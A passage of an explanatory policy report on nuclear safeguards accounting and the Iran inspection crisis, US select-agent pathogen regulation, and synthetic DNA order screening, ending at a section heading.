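A government with plutonium metal and a ready workshop could therefore finish the parts before the one-month deadline. The IAEA allows itself even longer in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

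### The balance equation

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates how much material is missing from each area:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. Staff measure 540 kg, so 60 kg is unaccounted for, or seven and a half significant quantities.

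A difference between the amount of plutonium a plant should have and the amount measured may be due to measurement error alone. The IAEA's benchmark for measurement error at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1 percent. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, this gives a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nobody took anything, the calculated difference would be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year in three. A negative difference would make it look as if the plant had gained plutonium.

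Inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they treat a difference as suspicious. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to detect a loss with 95 percent probability, it must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. That makes it 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

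A loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, is a tenth of a standard deviation and raises the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Inspectors can therefore learn almost nothing from an annual balance alone about whether someone has taken enough material for a bomb. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more thefts but also lead to more false accusations against governments.

### Miller's criticism and the IAEA's answer

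Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, published such a calculation in 1990 for a large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports Miller's result as 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Miller thought that the IAEA should treat its detection goals as the standard for effective inspection, and that large plutonium plants could not meet them.

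The IAEA knew about this gap. For a time it used a looser target, set at the loss that a plant's measurements could realistically reveal, so a plant with worse instruments had an easier target. The IAEA had dropped this standard by 1991, but Lyman suspected that dropping it merely hid the problem. He also pointed out that the 1 percent benchmark had not changed since Miller wrote, and it is still in the 2022 glossary. But the benchmark dates from the 1970s and describes what plants can achieve in normal operation, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence that the best instruments have not improved.

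The IAEA addresses this problem by closing the accounts more often and by also relying on seals and cameras. If the example plant drew up 50 balances a year, each would cover 160 kg. The standard deviation would fall to 1.6 kg, and inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of about 5.3 kg. Miller showed that weekly balances could in principle detect a sudden theft of one significant quantity.

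However, clearing out and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate how much plutonium is in the equipment while the plant runs. Errors in those estimates add to the 1.6 kg. More tests also mean more false alarms, about two and a half a year if each of the 50 weekly tests has a 5 percent chance of one. And someone could take 160 grams a week, which is tiny compared with the weekly error but adds up to 8 kg over the year. Adding up the weekly balances helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out. It doesn't help much if a badly calibrated tank reads wrong in the same direction every week.

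Seals and cameras avoid the statistical problem because they can reveal that someone has moved plutonium even when the scales cannot. But they have to cover every route out, and they need the government's cooperation, which is missing in the cases that matter most. Lyman quotes the designers of Rokkasho's inspection system as crediting its success above all to open cooperation between Japan, the operator and the IAEA.

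A case in Japan supports part of Miller's criticism. By 1994, a fuel factory in Tokaimura could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator attributed the discrepancy to powder sticking inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it, but its instruments were too imprecise to rule out a diversion. It spent $100 million replacing equipment and by November 1996 had reduced the missing amount to less than 10 kg. The explanation was apparently innocent, but establishing it took more than two years after the discrepancy became public, compared with a deadline of one month.

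Material accounting can detect a large loss, but it may do so too late. In 2005 a pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman notes that the plant's accountants noticed the discrepancy before its safety staff did, but only about eight months after the leak began. The plant's owner and the European inspectorate Euratom had previously described the plant's rapid accounting system as fully operational.

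### Plants that nobody declared

Better scales do not help inspectors find material that a government never declares. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture makes this point by listing the routes a country might take to a bomb. Traditional IAEA inspection addressed only one of them, in which the country joins the treaty, accepts inspection and then diverts material from a declared plant.

Iraq had accepted inspection of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, and inspectors had found the declared fuel in place. Its accounts balanced because they left out a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to look anywhere in the country. Iraq had spent years on the work, partly using large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War. Some of it had gone on at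 Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not normally enter.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some changes under its existing powers, such as having inspectors wipe surfaces in places they already visited and test the dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Other changes needed governments' consent, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol.

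The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* says the Additional Protocol extends declarations to everything from uranium mining to nuclear waste disposal. Governments must also report activities such as making centrifuge parts, even if no uranium is present. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, including buildings next to a declared plant. South Korea provides some evidence that this works. Its protocol took effect in 2004, and that year it admitted that scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000.

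The protocol is voluntary, and a country with something to hide has a reason to avoid it. By the early 2020s, according to Hiroshima for Peace, 45 countries had a full inspection agreement but no protocol in force. For these countries, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. For 72 countries with the protocol, it could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which it calls the broader conclusion. The broader conclusion still involves judgement, because inspectors cannot visit every building. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards acknowledged that the protocol would not ensure that inspectors found every secret activity.

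The IAEA also changed how it plans inspections. It used to decide how often to visit based on the type of plant and the amount of material, so countries with large nuclear industries received the most attention even if there was little reason to suspect them. Now, under its "state-level concept," analysts map each country's plausible routes to one significant quantity. A route might begin with diverting declared spent fuel, continue with unreported work at a declared reprocessing plant and end at a secret workshop. Analysts also consider the country's technical skills and how well it has cooperated with inspectors.

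This approach focuses inspectors' effort where cheating would be most feasible, but it can mean fewer checks at declared plants in trusted countries. Lyman objected to this trade-off when the IAEA was introducing it. He argued that terrorists might steal plutonium from a trusted country, so good accounting matters even where nobody suspects the government.

### Iran after June 2025

Iran is the hardest recent test of the system. It has had an inspection agreement since 1974. Under a 2015 deal with major powers, it limited its enrichment and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the protocol and stopped giving inspectors early designs of new plants. Inspectors could still measure uranium at declared plants, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

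On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

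The last account of Iran's uranium dates from the day the bombing began. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the enriched stockpile at 9,874.9 kg, most of it far below weapons grade. The most worrying part was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the IAEA estimated the rest, partly from the plants' past operating records. At 60 percent enrichment, this part of the stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten and a half significant quantities. Iran would probably enrich it further for a weapon, but most of the enrichment work is already done. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to this level.

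In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend a binding agreement. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. In November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. But on 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding detailed reporting on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

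In February 2026 the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, and asked to check the contents. Iran had already written that continuing threats made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped all inspection in Iran. Satellite images later showed damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

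Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. The visit helped them check the power station, but Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was elsewhere. The IAEA judged that the 2025 attacks had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unaffected. Damage alone therefore cannot explain the lack of access, although Iran can reasonably fear that undamaged sites will become targets.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It was the first time in 20 years that the board had done so, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that inspectors had entered no declared facility since June, and said that no technical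 or safety problem prevented a return. Iran replied that it had closed its facilities because of the attacks and that the board was ignoring the cause, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

The bombing helps explain why access has not resumed, but it cannot explain Iran's earlier failure to cooperate, because the board's finding of June 2025 came first. The United States, one of the governments demanding access, had bombed the sites along with Israel, and information about the uranium's location would also be useful for another attack.

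The deadlock continued into November. A confidential IAEA report, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), showed that the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the same four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

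The IAEA can still study satellite images, which show craters, new construction and traffic, but not what is in a sealed container underground. It therefore cannot verify how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. Estimates vary. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported early in 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent had survived. In September Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reported that the IAEA believed more than 200 kg of it was in the Isfahan tunnels and at Natanz. The inspection agreement has remained in force throughout, but inspectors can now check almost none of Iran's most dangerous material.

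If inspectors return, they will have to compare what they find with the figures from 13 June 2025. Some of the uranium may be under rubble or may have escaped from broken containers. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains one significant quantity. A shortfall of that size would look the same in the accounts whether a bomb had scattered the uranium or Iran had moved it to a secret plant. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to dig through the ruins and take samples, with Iran's help.

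## Select agents: vetting the people and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Bacteria are harder to account for than uranium because they multiply, so the US select-agent rules rely heavily on controlling who may hold a pathogen and where. Select agents are the approximately 60 pathogens and toxins that the US government has listed as a severe threat to people, animals or plants. They include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola virus, the foot-and-mouth virus and the poison ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, APHIS regulates those that threaten animals or crops, and they share responsibility for those that threaten both people and animals.

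### From mail-order plague to a national register

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist and member of the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a Maryland culture collection that supplies scientists. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. He aroused suspicion by phoning to ask why the order was taking so long, and police later found the vials in his car. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud over the order, and he received probation.

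Congress responded the next year with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes concern about how easily people could obtain disease-causing agents. Congress told the health department to list the dangerous ones and write procedures for transferring them. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received a listed agent, but a laboratory that already held one and never transferred it did not have to report it.

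The government therefore had no full list of holders in autumn 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. Investigators had to work out which laboratories held the strain.

Congress then extended the controls from shipments to possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required every holder to register, introduced a security check for each person with access, and added agricultural diseases to the list.

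In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues trace the next round of changes to two events. The FBI named an Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, as the sender of the anthrax letters, and a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from equipment in a select-agent laboratory where she was not approved to work. After several government reviews, new rules in 2012 created a stricter category, Tier 1, for the agents most open to deliberate misuse, such as anthrax, plague and Ebola. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must have more physical barriers and an alarm system, judge whether each person is suitable before giving access, and keep watching for warning signs afterwards.

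### One laboratory's path through the system

Suppose a university wants to develop a vaccine against tularaemia, a disease people can catch from ticks and rabbits. The bacterium that causes it is a Tier 1 agent. The university names a responsible official, who sends the government a description of the work and a list of the agents, rooms and people involved. Inspectors visit before the university gets its certificate, which covers only what the application described. If the scientists later want to use another room or change the aim of their experiments, they need an amendment. The Federal Select Agent Program reviewed and approved 960 amendments in 2024, more than half of them changes to existing work plans.

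Meanwhile, the FBI checks each person who will have access by electronically searching records for anything that legally bars them, such as a conviction. Approval lasts three years. The check does not cover whether someone is angry, in debt or under pressure. For a Tier 1 agent, the university has to look for such problems itself.

The university must get approval for the specific transfer of the bacteria, and only a laboratory registered for that agent may receive them. When the vials arrive, staff record what each contains, where it came from and which freezer it is in, and they log who takes it out. Staff could use these records to discover that a vial was missing, but probably not that someone had taken a drop from one.

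Inspectors return at least every three years, when the registration comes up for renewal, and sometimes without notice. If they find serious problems, the university normally has 30 days to fix them or can agree to a longer, supervised plan.

The rules count any worker's exposure as a "release," even if nothing escapes the building, so a technician who pricks a finger through a glove must report it immediately. The rules also require immediate reports of theft and loss, even if the vial turns up later.

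The programme can suspend or revoke a registration, refer a laboratory for a fine, or bring in the FBI. Knowingly holding a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison. Texas A&M did not report its 2006 brucellosis case until about a year later, after an outside group had asked for the records. The CDC halted the university's select-agent work, and the university paid a $1 million fine. But severe penalties are rare. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one laboratory to investigators over its inventory and records.

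### A smaller licensed community

The programme's figures show a clear decline over a decade in the number of institutions, which it calls entities, and a steeper one in the number of transfers between them:

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered entities | 291 | 230 |
| of which CDC is the lead agency | 251 | 193 |
| of which APHIS is the lead agency | 40 | 37 |
| Approved transfers | 463 | 231 |

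The number of entities fell by 21 percent and approved transfers fell by half. Nearly all the entities lost were registered with the CDC. Over the decade 105 entities withdrew, and newcomers only partly replaced them. Three left in 2024, although the total rose by four that year. All three said they no longer needed select agents, which could mean that a project had ended or that the paperwork was no longer worth the trouble.

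Three entities applied to join in 2024. Another 12 applications were carried over from earlier years, including two from 2019, one of which the programme approved five years after it arrived. The applicant may have caused the delay, since a new high-containment laboratory takes years to build. But the programme has fewer users and long waits, which are both signs of drift toward monopoly. The drift is slow, and the programme is still far from a monopoly, with 230 institutions and 8,902 approved people.

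The FBI's checks exclude few people. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the checks identified 18 people whom the law bars. That number has been between 10 and 30 each year since 2015. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions and three used drugs unlawfully. Four appealed and lost. The checks may also discourage people who expect to fail from applying, but nobody can count these people.

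In 2024, registered laboratories and others reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme's summary attributes the other eight losses to poor record keeping, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

The programme performed 196 inspections in 2024 and about 169 in 2025. The 2025 figure is an estimate based on the programme's summary of inspection reports, because it has not published a total for that year. Officials issued 164 final reports in 2025, seven of them for 2024 inspections, and had 12 still to finish. A lapse in federal funding limited the programme's work for 43 days in autumn 2025.

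According to the programme, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no worker deaths since 2003 and no reported illness among the public. The record is good, but it looks better because it leaves out exempt strains. Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago geneticist, died in 2009 after catching plague from a weakened strain he was studying. The rules exempt that strain because it does not normally make people ill, so the programme does not count his death.

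### What the rules cost

Scientists complained early on that the rules would slow research into the very diseases the rules were supposed to guard against. *Pathogen Security* reports that the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued this could leave society more vulnerable. If fewer laboratories study plague, there may be fewer vaccines and treatments when an outbreak comes, whether or not it was deliberate.

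Dias and colleagues tested the complaint in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (PNAS, 2010). They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2002 Act. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

By most measures the field grew. More scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola, newcomers joined, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But authors also began to leave the field faster, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. The largest change was in the research funding spent per paper, which rose to about two to five times its earlier level.

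The rules probably caused only part of this increase. After the anthrax letters, the National Institutes of Health raised its annual biodefence spending from about $50 million to more than $1.5 billion in three years. When research funding grows that fast, the number of papers rarely grows in proportion. Some of the new money also went to products such as vaccines, which need expensive trials and yield few papers. Funding for *Klebsiella*, the control, did not grow this way, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money.

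Berger and colleagues asked people in universities, companies and public health laboratories how the rules had burdened them. Some institutions had reduced the number of staff with access, or stopped inviting visiting scientists, to save on security checks. Others gave up select agents altogether. Researchers ran extra experiments just to satisfy inspectors, and some switched to organisms that need no permission. The study included only a limited number of people and did not estimate how common these responses were. Their accounts offer a possible explanation for the later fall in registrations, which Dias and colleagues could not have seen in 2010.

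Some laboratories must also follow stricter programmes that government agencies such as the Defense Department have added, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*.

### An approved insider and spores that were not dead

Bruce Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland for more than 20 years. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him over the anthrax letters, so no court tested the evidence. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone.

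Part of the evidence was genetic. Some of the spores in the letters grew into odd-looking colonies because of rare mutations. Scientists developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples contained all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask in Ivins's care. More than 100 people had access to that flask or to cultures grown from it, so investigators relied on other evidence to single out Ivins, including the unusually long nights he spent in the laboratory before the letters were posted.

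A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The mutations were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty.

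If the FBI was right that Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the rules prompted by the attacks would not have excluded him. He had no criminal conviction, and he kept working with anthrax for several years after the FBI checks began in 2003. The Tier 1 suitability reviews are a sensible response, but they work only if colleagues notice that something is wrong and report someone they may have known for decades.

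The Army was also responsible for the other large failure, which involved no bad intent. Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and sent them to laboratories developing detectors. Dead spores are exempt from the select-agent rules, so the recipients did not need to register. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that spores it had received could still grow. By July the Defense Department had traced live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and the total later rose. Shipments had gone on for more than a decade, but nobody fell ill.

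Defense Department reviewers found that scientists had no agreed standard for how much radiation to use or how to check that it had worked. Checking is hard because a small sample can miss surviving spores. If ten spores survive in a tube and staff test a twentieth of the liquid, each spore has a 95 percent chance of being in the untested part, so the chance of missing all ten is about 60 percent (0.95^10). New rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their method of killing a pathogen before treating the result as exempt.

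### Pathogens outside the register

In 2014 government scientists clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus that dated from the 1950s and had been there through all the changes in the law. The virus in at least two was still alive.

Such finds are fairly common, though they rarely involve smallpox. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) counts at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that discovered a select agent they were not registered to have. Often a scientist had left and nobody had taken over the samples. Some labels used outdated names for the pathogen. The true number is higher by an unknown amount, because the count includes only what someone found, recognised and reported.

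Institutions try to catch these cases by asking researchers to report them. Kansas State University's *Support research safety* (2026) told researchers to check their inventories and notify the select-agent office by 1 July if they were using any listed toxin. The government also wants a separate form for discoveries, which laboratories have until now reported on the form for thefts and losses. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) reports that the CDC asked for comments on the new form in September.

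Unregistered laboratories also receive select agents in patients' blood samples. A hospital technician may open a routine sample on an ordinary bench and learn days later that it contained the tularaemia bacterium. The hospital must then report the finding and either destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered laboratory, or register itself. In 2024 unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 reports of releases. Of the 945 people who received medical attention or monitoring afterwards, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories. Vetting would not have protected the hospital staff, because they did not know what they were handling.

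The rules also do not apply to dangerous organisms that are not on the list. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory inside. The CDC read the labels and identified at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite, but no select agents. A congressional committee later criticised the CDC for not testing the samples, since one freezer was labelled "Ebola". Nearly four years after the discovery, state officials were still removing material for destruction, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the man convicted of running the laboratory was still awaiting sentence, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

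### Smallpox and the move toward monopoly

The last known case of smallpox was in 1978. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the virus at the university and died. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and persuaded governments to destroy their stocks or hand them over. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus: the CDC's in Atlanta and one in Moscow, whose collection later moved to the Vector institute in Siberia.

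The two laboratories that hold the known stocks of smallpox virus have close to a monopoly, although other scientists can still benefit. Research with the live virus needs the approval of a WHO committee, and WHO teams inspect both sites. Scientists have used the stocks to test antiviral drugs. In 1996 WHO's member states agreed that the laboratories should destroy the remaining virus by June 1999, but the states have put off the date ever since, mainly because some governments want more research first.

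Consolidation was possible because eradication had removed the virus from nature, and doctors no longer needed to diagnose or treat smallpox. But anthrax still infects cattle, and in 2024 American laboratories reported 214 findings of the tularaemia bacterium in people, animals and ticks or insects. If a government locked up every research sample of either bacterium, both would still be available in nature, and hospitals and vets would lose the reference strains they need.

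The security of the two repositories also depends on the governments that own them. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that it had produced smallpox by the tonne in the 1980s, while Moscow was one of the two official guardians of the virus. Confining the virus to two repositories offers less protection if others can build it from its published genome. The select-agent rules cover complete viral genomes that can produce an infectious virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that they don't cover shorter dangerous sequences.

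### Are the rules too strict?

Scientists often cite the case of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived, and he signed a statement that he had probably destroyed the vials by accident. He later withdrew it. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials, but convicted him of sending plague samples to Tanzania without a permit and of fraud over research contracts. He served about two years in prison. Prosecutors had grounds for some of the charges, but the case might make other scientists hesitate to report missing vials, and the system depends on such reports.

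Regulators now accept part of the complaint. When APHIS (2024) announced that it would take five agents off the list, it conceded that the rules "limit the amount and types of research" into countermeasures and said that the change would advance research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Three of the five are species of *Brucella*, the bacteria behind the Texas A&M fine. APHIS judged that they posed little risk of a large outbreak because modern farming limits their spread between farms.

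The change took effect in January 2025, almost five years after APHIS first asked for comments on it, even though commenters overwhelmingly supported removing *Brucella* and the law requires a review of the list every two years. Officials might be blamed for an attack if they remove an agent too early, but nobody notices when a late removal delays a vaccine. Congress partly corrected this in 2018 by telling the Agriculture Department to consider explicitly whether listing an agent does more harm to research than good.

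According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the same revision that shortened the list also moved Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects, into Tier 1. Regulators had proposed downgrading the botulism bacteria but kept them in Tier 1. Further rules on laboratory safety and security, proposed in 2024, were still under discussion when the revised list came out.

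The best argument for the rules is that Harris could not do the same thing today. A culture collection would need federal approval to ship him plague bacteria, and to get that approval he would need a registered, inspected laboratory and would have to pass an FBI check himself. The rules therefore close the easiest route for someone with no laboratory and little skill. They are much less useful against a trained insider, and nobody can say how many people they have deterred, because few have ever tried. The absence of an attack with stolen select agents since 2003 is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules work.

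Strict rules are therefore easiest to justify for the few agents that could cause mass casualties, and for outsiders trying to get them. The case is weaker for agents such as *Brucella*, which required the same paperwork but posed a smaller danger. Removing these agents also makes the programme's figures harder to interpret. The three *Brucella* species were the agents most often registered with the CDC in 2024, so many laboratories may since have left the register while continuing the same work. A further fall in registrations could therefore mean that access has widened.

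## Pathogens that can be made from published sequences

The select-agent rules work best against someone who has to get a pathogen from a laboratory that already has it. But scientists can now make some viruses from their genetic sequences. Public databases contain the sequences of most well-studied viruses, and companies sell DNA made to order.

The law on possession still requires anyone who makes a listed virus this way to register. But the maker no longer needs a vial from someone else, so the physical obstacle that used to reinforce the law is gone.

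### Three rebuilt viruses

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus without starting from live virus. Virologists were not very surprised, because others had shown in 1981 that a DNA copy of the genome could produce the virus. The policy debate changed because the Stony Brook team had worked from sequence data and DNA that anyone could buy. Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists, called the work a warning that terrorists could make a biological weapon without having the natural virus. The result also complicated plans for ending polio, since destroying the last laboratory stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone.

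The influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919 had disappeared, and no laboratory had a sample. Over about a decade, scientists pieced together its genome from victims' preserved tissue, and in 2005 a CDC team rebuilt the virus in a high-security laboratory. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count this among the episodes that confirmed that safeguards could be circumvented. That description fits poorly, because government scientists did the work with approval. The episode did show that an extinct virus could be rebuilt, and it shifted the debate to whether such work should be published. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel advising the US government, reviewed the work beforehand and supported publication. The government then added the rebuilt virus to the select-agent list, which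 restricted who could work with it but left the sequence public.

In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published their synthesis of horsepox, an unregulated relative of smallpox with a genome of similar size. Smallpox had seemed safer from reconstruction because its genome is large, and the result weakened the case for relying on two guarded repositories to keep others from obtaining it. The team's commercial partner wanted a better smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that a safer vaccine already existed and that publishing the method could help someone make smallpox. That year the White House science office began reviewing the government's advice to DNA companies, but the review soon stalled and didn't restart until 2020.

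All three teams were experts with well-equipped laboratories. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that sceptics think such work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people have to learn in the laboratory. They therefore think cheaper DNA adds less to the danger than the headlines suggested.

### Moving control to the DNA supplier

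If the sequence is public, the next place to apply control is where it is made into physical DNA. In June 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed checking every DNA synthesis order against the select agents. He also wanted a clearinghouse that would look for related orders placed with different companies.

Congress first turned to criminal law, and in December 2004 it made unauthorised synthesis of smallpox punishable by 25 years to life in prison. But the law covered any virus containing at least 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included vaccinia, the virus used in the vaccine. DNA companies worried that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious crime, and in 2006 the biosecurity board recommended repealing the provision.

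That June a reporter for the *Guardian* used an invented company name to order a piece of smallpox DNA, delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped the reporter keep the risk low, and the piece was far too short to make a virus, with 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters. But the order showed that many suppliers were not checking orders. Within months seven companies had formed a consortium to agree on precautions, because they wanted sensible rules in place before an incident led to bad ones. The consortium relied on volunteers and faded away, but in 2009 five companies founded a more durable one, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

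When a university laboratory orders a gene for vaccine research from a member company, the company checks that the university exists, that the contact details are genuine and that the customer is not on a government watchlist. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genomes. If it resembles a regulated pathogen, an expert reviews the order, because harmless and dangerous organisms share many genes and many matches are innocent. The expert can accept the order, ask the customer what it is for, or refuse it, and the company can take unresolved concerns to the FBI.

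Human review is the expensive part of screening. If a company receives 10,000 orders a week and its software flags 1 percent, staff must investigate 100, nearly all from legitimate scientists. A more sensitive setting that flags 3 percent would triple the work. Companies have to cover the cost of review from the price of DNA, which keeps falling. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed dropping human review and matching orders automatically against a fixed list. Critics objected that this would catch less than many companies' existing methods, and the suppliers abandoned the idea within months.

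### From advice to a condition of funding

The US health department published its first screening guidance in 2010, and it was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants. The biosecurity board had suggested in 2006 that the government require its grant recipients to buy only from companies that screen, but the White House did not adopt such a requirement until April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that requirement within 90 days. They took 18 months, during which companies and universities did not know what the government would require.

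The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 letters or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and maintain the list of worrying sequences, so suppliers will no longer just vouch for themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

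The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and could remove the DNA supplier from the process. A newly bought machine must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Control therefore moves again, from the DNA supplier to the machine's manufacturer.

Other governments have gone less far or have not finished. Mehta and Hopkins compare their efforts:

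| Place | Rule | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, November 2026 | Suppliers that want customers with federal life-science funding |
| European Union | Proposed law, December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue |
| New Zealand | Bill, stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if the bill passes |
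| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; screening is voluntary |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, though large suppliers such as BGI follow the consortium's standards |

### Keeping the software up to date

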